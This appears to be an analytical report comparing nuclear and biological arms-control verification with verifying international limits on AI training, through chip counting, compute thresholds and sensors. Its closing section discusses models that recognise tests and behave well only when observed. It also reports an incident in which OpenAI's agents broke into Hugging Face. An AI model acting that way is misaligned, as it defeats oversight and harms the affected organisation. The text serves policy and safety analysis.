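The IAEA's methods and the warhead checks centre on two scarce materials, uranium and plutonium. Biological weapons consist of disease-causing organisms or toxins. Organisms multiply, so a large stock can grow from a sample too small to see. Nobody can therefore set a biological equivalent of the significant quantity, and an exact count of what a laboratory holds is a poor guide to what it could hold a month later.

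### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. Vaynman and Volpe, who compared arms control across some two dozen military technologies, report that the drafters left verification out deliberately because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspection. The United States also saw little need for verification. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. American officials thought such weapons had little military value, so they assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

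A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Yang (2007), in *Biological Inspections in Iraq*, notes that no state had done so, partly because everyone expected one of the five permanent members to veto an investigation. Russia made the first complaint in 2022, with a debunked claim about Ukraine, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

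The convention defines a biological weapon by its purpose. The same bacteria are legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme, and states may also study them for defence. openDemocracy points out that inspectors' findings at a biotechnology site may therefore be inconclusive. Even a secret military laboratory working on biological warfare agents is not proof of a violation.

### Distinguishability and integration

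Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and the cost of each additional use. Inspectors have to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

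| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology is in the same row as biotechnology because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, and its plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so a government reveals little by letting inspectors in. The plants are separate largely because the material is expensive, dangerous and of little use except for power and weapons.

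Biotechnology has no such boundary. Daley points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated trade secrets. He places large AI computing clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only arms control agreement Vaynman and Volpe find for a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

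### Biopreparat and the defectors

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that developed and produced biological weapons. The main account of how outsiders investigated it is *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits described below. (He is not the Robert Kelley who inspected Iraq's nuclear programme.) Kelly writes that an accidental release of anthrax from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 made the West suspicious but led to no concerted response. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence, but not enough to persuade their leaders to act.

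That changed in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior research director at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the work. Britain and the United States then confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew more of the network. He later recalled that when he delivered the Soviet reply to a British–American complaint of May 1990, a deputy foreign minister said he knew that nothing in the reply was true.

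### What the visitors could establish

In January 1991 a British–American team of at most 15 people, including interpreters, visited four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. Long negotiations over the terms had given the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their test chambers were for agricultural projects. Alibekov, who had been on the Soviet side during these visits, later confirmed the deception.

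In a September 1992 agreement, Russia promised to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The team saw four more sites in 1993 and 1994, one of them Obolensk again. Some shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, but Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the team would have had to give up another visit to inspect those organisations. At three of the sites, the team still found evidence of activity since 1975 that did not fit civilian work, such as large production capacity in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

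The visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the team saw. David Kelly thinks the visits also encouraged President Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. But the visitors never found conclusive evidence, and Russia never let them into the military sites. They could not establish whether the programme had ended. In 2002 Western experts still disagreed about whether it was active, dormant or beyond revival.

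Britain and the United States had given up their own offensive programmes decades earlier, so the visitors had probably never made such weapons. This does not seem to have hindered them much on site. They recognised a weapons-filling hall without having worked in one, and the problems David Kelly describes are mainly refused access, short visits, disputes over sampling and false explanations. He calls the first team's success remarkable given its limited experience of verification, though he is judging his own colleagues and nobody knows what they overlooked. He also says follow-up visits would have needed a broader range of expertise.

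The visitors also judged their hosts' explanations against what defectors had told them about which institutes mattered and what the staff there worked on, rather than relying on their own knowledge. Being out of the field did more harm in 1972, when American officials assumed that the Soviet Union would find biological weapons as unattractive as they did. Analysts later made a similar mistake about Iraq's calutrons.

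The Soviet side had demanded visits in return. In February 1994 Russian inspectors went to two American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. David Kelly doubts that the visits endangered any trade secrets, but they alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry. He considers that reaction one reason the United States later rejected inspections under the convention.

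### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Iraq had lost a war, so the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far more access there than anyone had in Russia. But Iraq maintained that its biological work had consisted only of ten people doing basic military research, which had produced ten papers. UNSCOM had no defector to contradict this.

In autumn 1994, according to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM reviewed the programme and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired. Growth media are the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. That December UNSCOM asked several governments about sales to Iraq. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that Israel supplied papers documenting a British company's sale of 10 tons of growth media.

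According to a United Nations report of April 1995, an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kg of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of all such media a year. The purchase would have lasted them 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

UNSCOM could find about 22,000 kg still in storage. Suppose that hospitals had taken everything they used from 1988 to 1994 from this one purchase, at the full 200 kg a year. That would account for another 1,400 kg:

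39,000 − 22,000 − 1,400 = 15,600 kg unexplained

This calculation has the same form as the IAEA's material balance, except that one term is an estimate of reasonable demand. The inspectors could make that estimate by knowing how hospitals work, without knowing how to make a weapon. The gap was 40 per cent of the purchase, so they could detect it without precise measurements.

The details made an innocent explanation harder to believe:

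- Diagnostic laboratories buy media in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, because it spoils quickly once opened. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg.
- The purchase left out the types that hospitals used most.
- Iraq called it a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990.
- The health ministry had gone on ordering small packs, including a few kilograms of two types of which the import agency had just bought more than two tonnes.

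Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth media to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. But Iraq had not resupplied those hospitals, although it still had plenty of the same media in good condition. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (June 1995) concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used at least part of its purchases to produce biological weapons agents. Iraq would not discuss the matter unless it saw progress towards lifting sanctions. On 1 July it admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive programme and produced agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

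UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". This gives UNSCOM slightly too much credit, since Iraq also hoped to have the sanctions lifted. Hussein Kamel's defection cannot explain this first admission, because he left Baghdad five weeks later, on 7 August. David Kelly overlooks this when he writes that Iraq, like the Soviet Union, denied everything until a major defector spoke. The defection does explain Iraq's further admission on 17 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The accounting had helped to expose the programme, but it could not show how much of the missing media had gone into weapons.

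UNSCOM never established a material balance for Iraq's biological weapons program. Iraq had destroyed weapons and materials in 1991 without inspectors present, and UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production figures in July 1995 to account for the missing growth media. A 1999 United Nations report says that a biological material balance was impossible because there was "no firm basis for either side". A plutonium plant's records can be wrong too, but inspectors can weigh what the plant holds and calculate what its reactor could have made.

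The sites that UNSCOM had to watch also show how high integration makes inspection harder. In October 1995 it was monitoring 79 sites, including 35 research and university sites, eight diagnostic laboratories and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. As far as UNSCOM knew, only five of the 79 had played a significant role in the weapons programme. Finding a fermenter in a dairy was not by itself evidence of a violation, as finding uranium at an undeclared site was for the IAEA's nuclear inspectors in Iraq.

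The biological inspectors therefore had to judge what people were doing with ordinary equipment. Kraatz-Wadsack (2022), a former inspector, writes in *Experience in biological monitoring in Iraq* that the most powerful tool was unannounced visits by "knowledgeable inspectors", backed by teams living in the country. Cameras and seals are less useful in biology than in nuclear safeguards, so more depends on the inspector's own understanding.

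### Technology or politics?

In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined possible ways to verify the convention, and from 1995 states negotiated a protocol that would have added visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002) reports that few states had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) recounts that in December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed terminating the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up without agreement.

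Some negotiators blamed the technology, arguing that dual-use equipment had spread so widely that nobody could verify the convention without intrusive inspections. Daley accepts that this mattered, but also lists political disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, which he thinks the technology made harder to settle.

Biotechnology is a weak explanation for why the Biological Weapons Convention originally lacked inspections. States negotiated the convention before genetic engineering began to transform the industry in 1973, so there were fewer commercial secrets to protect. The Soviet Union had also resisted inspections of suspected nuclear tests, which didn't involve biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe rate the convention as only "moderate" support for their theory. They suggest that governments may have failed to press for monitoring in 1972 because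 they needed an agreement or misjudged Soviet intentions.

By 2001 the technology mattered more, because the industry was large, innovative and opposed to inspections, but it still did not make an inspectorate impossible. Chemical plants are also hard to tell from weapons plants and have many civilian uses, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, had fewer secrets to lose, and could be persuaded by governments to accept inspections.

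Iraq is further evidence that inspectors with enough access can expose a biological programme, although UNSCOM needed four years and powers that no undefeated state has granted. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Dando and Whitby (2024) think rapid change is unlikely, and that an effective system would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

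## Detecting large AI training runs by tracking chips

AI inspectors might be able to count chips, a scarce input of the kind that biological weapons inspectors lacked. A training run for one of the most capable AI models uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and they use a lot of electricity. Algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI progress, are harder to track.

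In the strongest version of the nuclear analogy, advanced chips correspond to uranium and plutonium, and data centres correspond to enrichment plants. States would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them. The equivalent of the significant quantity would be a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer would have to declare a training run or would be barred from carrying it out. An inspector could detect a forbidden project from its hardware without being able to build the model.

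### How chips compare with uranium

The first detailed comparison with nuclear arms control appears to be Baker's 2023 study of rules on AI development that uses very large numbers of chips. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame, provided governments prepare. They would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and a limited initial system that they could quickly extend, as the IAEA started with research reactors before covering whole countries.

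Chips are easier to track than uranium in two respects. First, few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Second, each chip can carry a unique identifier. Inspectors who weigh uranium powder have to accept some measurement error, but a count of numbered chips should be exact.

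Uranium gives inspectors a different advantage because its isotopes record what people have done to it. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used only to answer customers' questions. Baker finds no obvious AI equivalent of environmental sampling, and no nuclear precedent for checking how someone has used a computer. Inspectors therefore have to find out separately where the chips are and what they are being used for.

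### Counting the declared chips

In Baker's design, each state reports the location, specifications and identifier of every advanced AI chip and chip-making machine. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. They also watch the gates of chip factories, much as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, and look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials. When an owner scraps old chips, inspectors check that the chips go into the furnace.

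The sampling is easy. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. Each random pick has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still in place, so the chance that 46 picks all miss the diversion is

0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 0.094

and the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the same answer. If the country had moved only 500 chips, they would need about 460 checks.

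The method also works for much larger stocks. Baker calculates that if the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and 10,000 were enough for a violation, inspectors would have to examine some 580,000 chips a year. He estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year when taking inventories. Inspectors would have to examine only about 4,700 chips a year for the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide.

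These inspectors would not need to know anything about AI, but they would have to be as skilled in hardware security as the chip owner's engineers to tell whether someone had tampered with a chip or given its identifier to another chip. The IAEA similarly has to match a plant's laboratory at measurement.

Random checks of declared chips cannot detect undeclared ones. A country that left 5,000 chips out of its declaration would pass every check, just as Iraq passed inspections of its declared reactors. The IAEA has seldom found hidden plants by itself. Baker counts four states in which it investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. Intelligence agencies mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the IAEA had special powers after the country's defeat in war.

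### What the declared chips are doing

An inspector who has located all the chips in a data centre still has to find out whether they are being used for forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that record data such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

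The sensor layer might let an inspector check what a company's chips have done without exposing the company's secrets. The operator declares every job its chips have run. A secure computer that both sides trust reruns a random sample of the jobs and checks that the results match. Power meters then show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. The inspector learns only whether the declaration passes these checks.

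Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access, which can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, while most of the more elegant technical methods need years of research.

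Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the IAEA already uses, and judges how feasible each counterpart is technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. A public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments rates high on feasibility because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates medium. A compulsory inventory of all the hardware in a data centre rates low because no international body has the power to demand one.

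| Method | What it measures | Who must agree | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip has run | Chip makers, owners and their governments | Basic versions, already common | Designs that rival states can both trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Data centre operators and their governments | Perhaps some suitable devices | A way to match the traffic to a declared job |
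| Power and other sensors | Whether declared jobs explain all the chips' work | Data centre operators and their governments | Perhaps some suitable sensors | Trusted computers for repeating jobs, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Inspections and cameras | The number and location of chips | Data centre operators and their governments | Everything needed to begin | Protection against smuggling |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Governments, which must let people speak safely | Precedents in other fields | Evidence of how well they work against a determined state |
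| National intelligence | Any part of a violation, including hidden sites | Nobody | Existing agencies | Findings that other countries can check |
| Public database | Announcements, papers, patents and shipments | Nobody | The IAEA's nuclear version | Funding and staff |
| Compulsory hardware inventory | All equipment at a site | Governments and companies | The IAEA's nuclear version | An authority with legal power |

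Methods that don't require anyone's consent are available now, but they reveal little about what a particular chip is doing. The IAEA's system was built on compulsory inventories, and Krawec considers the AI equivalent the furthest from being achievable.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a cheat could probably get round the technical layers until there has been substantial progress. MIRI's *Summary* gives the example of a chip that proves roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers, since the delay limits how far away it can be. A well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key with which the chip identifies itself and make it appear to be somewhere else. Any such device also requires one side to trust equipment that the other made or handled, which is the problem that held up the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier.

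One way to reduce this problem is to monitor the whole site from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enter and leave a cluster of chips at its connection to the outside world, much as inspectors watched the gate at Votkinsk. The recordings would provide raw evidence for checking declared work, but finding undeclared chips would require other methods.

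### Chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. This could work well for chips that have not yet been made, because there are few factories to watch. Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But the individual data centres it has identified, in a search limited to large sites, hold only 15 per cent.

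Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, and nobody is likely to have gathered them in one place. Even so, the untraced chips would make up about 5 per cent of the world's stock, and a hidden project would need far fewer.

Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test with satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test did not account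 for concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check individually, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Unlike Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, a small data centre would not stand out by its power supply.

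Inspectors would depend on human sources to find data centres too small for satellites to recognise. A draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests interviewing those who build and run data centres, including the technicians who install the cooling. It also proposes sting operations and monitoring of the black market in chips. A customs investigator could do much of this without knowing how AI models learn.

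### A signature that shrinks

How much hardware must inspectors be able to find? Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, achieves in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 1.4 kW for each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 45 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1 kW per chip, which gives 32 MW. Either way, satellites should be able to recognise the site if nobody has disguised it.

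But developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. If efficiency triples every year, after two years the same result takes a ninth of the hardware, or about 3,600 chips and 5 MW. Satellites can't reliably pick out a site that small.

Tripling is probably too slow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability and compares each model's position with the computation used to train it. It estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is the best estimate for setting a threshold, because the threshold has to follow that decline. At that rate, the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after about eight months, and about 890 chips and 1.3 MW after two years.

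| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5 times | 5,100 | 7 MW |
| Simple tripling | 3 times | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 890 | 1.3 MW |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60 times | 9 | 12.5 kW |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli averages figures for training with figures for running finished models. MIRI looks at the model that matches an existing level of capability with the least training compute, which is what matters for a latecomer, but its average depends on subjective weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes a range of roughly two to six times a year from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues' own range runs from no improvement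 to a fiftyfold improvement a year, so after two years the run could still need all 32,000 chips, or only 13.

The lowest numbers are also open to doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale. For very small training runs, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for language models in general. Savings may therefore come more slowly for smaller runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes progress as fast, on the order of several times a year, but the exact figures as unreliable.

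The significant quantity for plutonium stays at 8 kg. If it shrank sixfold a year, it would be about 220 g after two years, and the IAEA would have to redesign its inspections before finishing them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, which makes developers at the capability frontier easier to detect. Chip tracking is therefore good at showing who is ahead, but much worse at stopping others from reaching, a few years later, a level the leaders have already passed. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, the hardware needed to reach it keeps shrinking after it first becomes attainable, leaving less for inspectors to detect.

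Some proposed limits on training runs are below what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit, in MIRI's draft treaty, is equivalent to about 320 chips running for 90 days. The treaty therefore relies on tracking the chips, and would monitor any group with more computing power than 16 H100s.

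Shrinking runs also make the accounting inside declared data centres harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator explains enough of its chips' time that the remainder is too small for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days, and the run above uses about 2.9 million, so the operator has to account for at least 68 per cent of the chips' time. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the run would take only 80,000 chip-days, and the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

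The IAEA has the same difficulty with large reprocessing plants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared chips to still work as the threshold falls, because it would cover each chip individually. That is plausible if each chip has a secure device attached, but not if the monitoring relies on accounting for totals.

### More capability without a bigger run

A threshold on training can also miss gains that need little or no new training. Daley points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new capabilities when users give them more computation. A developer can also improve an existing model with a relatively small amount of further training. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for such training, which 32 chips could reach in 90 days.

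Defenders of chip tracking can reply that running a model takes chips too, so inspectors who know where the chips are could limit how much computation anyone devotes to a single model at any stage of development. This is a good argument for counting chips, but not for relying on a training threshold. Such limits would also require far more intrusive rules, because ordinary customers use the same chips all day.

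A developer might also spread the chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several smaller data centres act as one. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could carry out the run described above, and each would draw only about 7 MW. Counting chips instead of buildings partly solves this problem, provided someone adds up the totals across companies and countries.

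Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas answering a question only requires text to pass in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything else. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. But the speed limit on outside connections depends on the best available training method, and better methods may need less communication.

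Copied models are a harder problem for the nuclear analogy. Stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original and every chip in place, so the accounts still balance. Daley warns that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Annual inspections could miss an entire 90-day run, while monthly inspections would give inspectors two or three chances to detect it.

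Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights of powerful models inside a few very secure data centres and watching those centres closely. This might work for a model whose owner wants to protect it, but it can't help once a copy has escaped or the owner has published the weights. Whoever has a copy still needs chips to run it, so tracking chips might limit how many copies people can run at once, though a single copy may be enough to do harm.

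### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley's main objection is that inspections could reveal sensitive information, even if all the equipment worked. He imagines a treaty in which the United States and China declare any large training run in advance and a joint body checks the declarations. The inspectors might need to know how many chips each country has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. Each country's inspectors could then work out how quickly the other can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

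Even a series of bare totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better AI analysis would extract more information from the same records, including old ones the other side had kept. A country that fears this will share less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor may make agreement harder to reach.

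According to Baker's history, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear plants. AI companies and governments might likewise accept disclosing where their data centres are. However, a large data centre may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies on the same chips, whereas a missile base has only one use. This makes the data centre more like the drug company sites that Russian inspectors visited in 1994.

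The objection is much stronger for some methods than for others. A count of chips reveals a country's total computing capacity, which Epoch AI already estimates from outside. Records of each chip's activity reveal far more. Daley proposes a system that would let inspectors learn only whether the inspected party is complying, and let that party check what information left the building. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

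The leading country might also refuse because Daley's treaty mainly provides warning, and a country that expects a decisive advantage from being first has little reason to warn anyone. Better instruments would not give that country a reason to restrain itself.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Several public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. Others reject the idea, including Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn in their essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Krawec, who cites the essay, says such rejections usually rest on broad differences in the technology, the prospects for enforcement or the role of states. She takes no side on whether to create an international AI body, but argues that some of the IAEA's tools could be useful without one.

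In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage defends the idea with reservations. He thinks chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, but at least nine nuclear powers. An inspectorate could track the ten largest data centres, which each cost billions of dollars, and check them against basic safety and security standards. Tracking the hundred largest would be much harder, and the thousand largest harder still.

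Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium more easily than they could tell whether the government had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might know a data centre's exact capacity without knowing that its owner had switched off an important safety feature. A nuclear deal can aim to keep a country a year away from a bomb, which leaves time for diplomacy, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or even seconds.

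Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, is more concerned with what happens after detection. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended its privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the UN Security Council. Wasil still thinks such bodies can be useful. He suggests that an AI agreement should aim to allow more time for safety research and need not be permanent.

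In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I scored highest, at about 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores mean little, but the highest scores went mostly to treaties between the two superpowers. For AI, they expect reporting duties and agreed triggers for action to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data. This suggests a body closer to Brundage's modest version than to a full copy of the IAEA.

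Critics and defenders disagree partly because they expect the institution to do different jobs. The critics' doubts about the technology are stronger against a body that claims to detect dangerous capabilities wherever they appear than against one that counts chips in the largest data centres and reports discrepancies.

### Who can set the threshold

An inspector far less capable than the leading AI developers could do most chip tracking. Inspectors do not need to be able to build a leading model to count chips, watch factory gates, read power meters, or rerun a computing job and compare the result with the declared one. Some of this work needs first-rate hardware engineers, but an inspectorate could recruit them from chip companies, and they would not need to know how the newest models learn.

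Baker and colleagues treat choosing a rule that actually prevents the harm as a separate problem from checking compliance with it. To set the threshold, someone must judge how much computation a dangerous capability takes with the best methods available at the time, including unpublished methods and old ones that the leaders have abandoned, like Iraq's calutrons.

Suppose an inspectorate expects efficiency to triple each year and lowers its threshold accordingly, but efficiency rises sixfold each year. After two years the threshold is four times too high. A developer could then build a model that the rule was meant to prevent, declare everything honestly and pass every inspection, and the inspectors would find no sign of the mistake in their records.

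Nuclear inspectors can use the same planning figure for decades, but an AI inspectorate would need new advice at least every year. The people best placed to give it work at the leading laboratories. When the IAEA needed weapon designers in Iraq, it borrowed them from countries it was not investigating. The AI experts would work for the companies under inspection, which have commercial reasons to keep a new training method secret and to prefer a high threshold.

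The inspectorate could require developers to report efficiency gains confidentially, though it would need staff able to recognise an incomplete report. It could also set the threshold well below the best estimate. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, allowing for two years of unnoticed progress means dividing the threshold by 36, which would bring many more harmless projects under inspection.

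## Inspecting AI models more capable than the inspector

Setting a compute threshold requires judging what a model trained above it could do. Inspectors can detect a large project by counting chips, but the count doesn't show what the project's model can do or whether it will behave in ordinary use as it did in testing. These judgments get harder as the model's capabilities move further beyond the inspector's.

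Nuclear inspection is good mainly at finding the project and measuring its material, because plutonium does not behave differently when somebody measures it. An inspector who draws 176 containers at random from a store of 400 can rely on the sampling calculation, since picking a container does not change its contents.

Inspected states did hide things. Iraq moved its magnets from camp to camp, and Iranian officials kept notes of their false answers so that they could repeat them. But the people hiding things were no smarter than the inspectors. The uranium also could not respond to being measured, whereas an AI model might.

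### What a test can establish

Testers judge a capability by giving the model tasks and seeing whether it succeeds. A model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with more skilled testers. One reason is that performance depends partly on the software combined with the model to make an AI agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October 2026 that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The reliability of a negative result therefore depends on the tester's skill, whereas a nuclear inspector with an accurate scale gets the right weight however little he knows about bombs.

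The difficulty grows if the model can recognise a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 100, and testers give it 500 tasks that look like ordinary work. The chance that they see nothing wrong is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 per cent. Now suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Only 50 tests still count, and the chance of seeing nothing wrong rises to 0.99⁵⁰, about 61 per cent. If it recognises every test, no number of them is enough. The IAEA's sampling formula has no term for this, because no container needs one.

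### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Companies use their models internally long before release, and a model with aims its developers did not intend could do serious harm before outsiders test it. Much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot assess by testing the model alone. And the model may notice that someone is testing it.

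A July 2026 incident supports Apollo's case for wider access, though Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, has an interest in getting that access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, well before any test of a finished model could have caught the problem.

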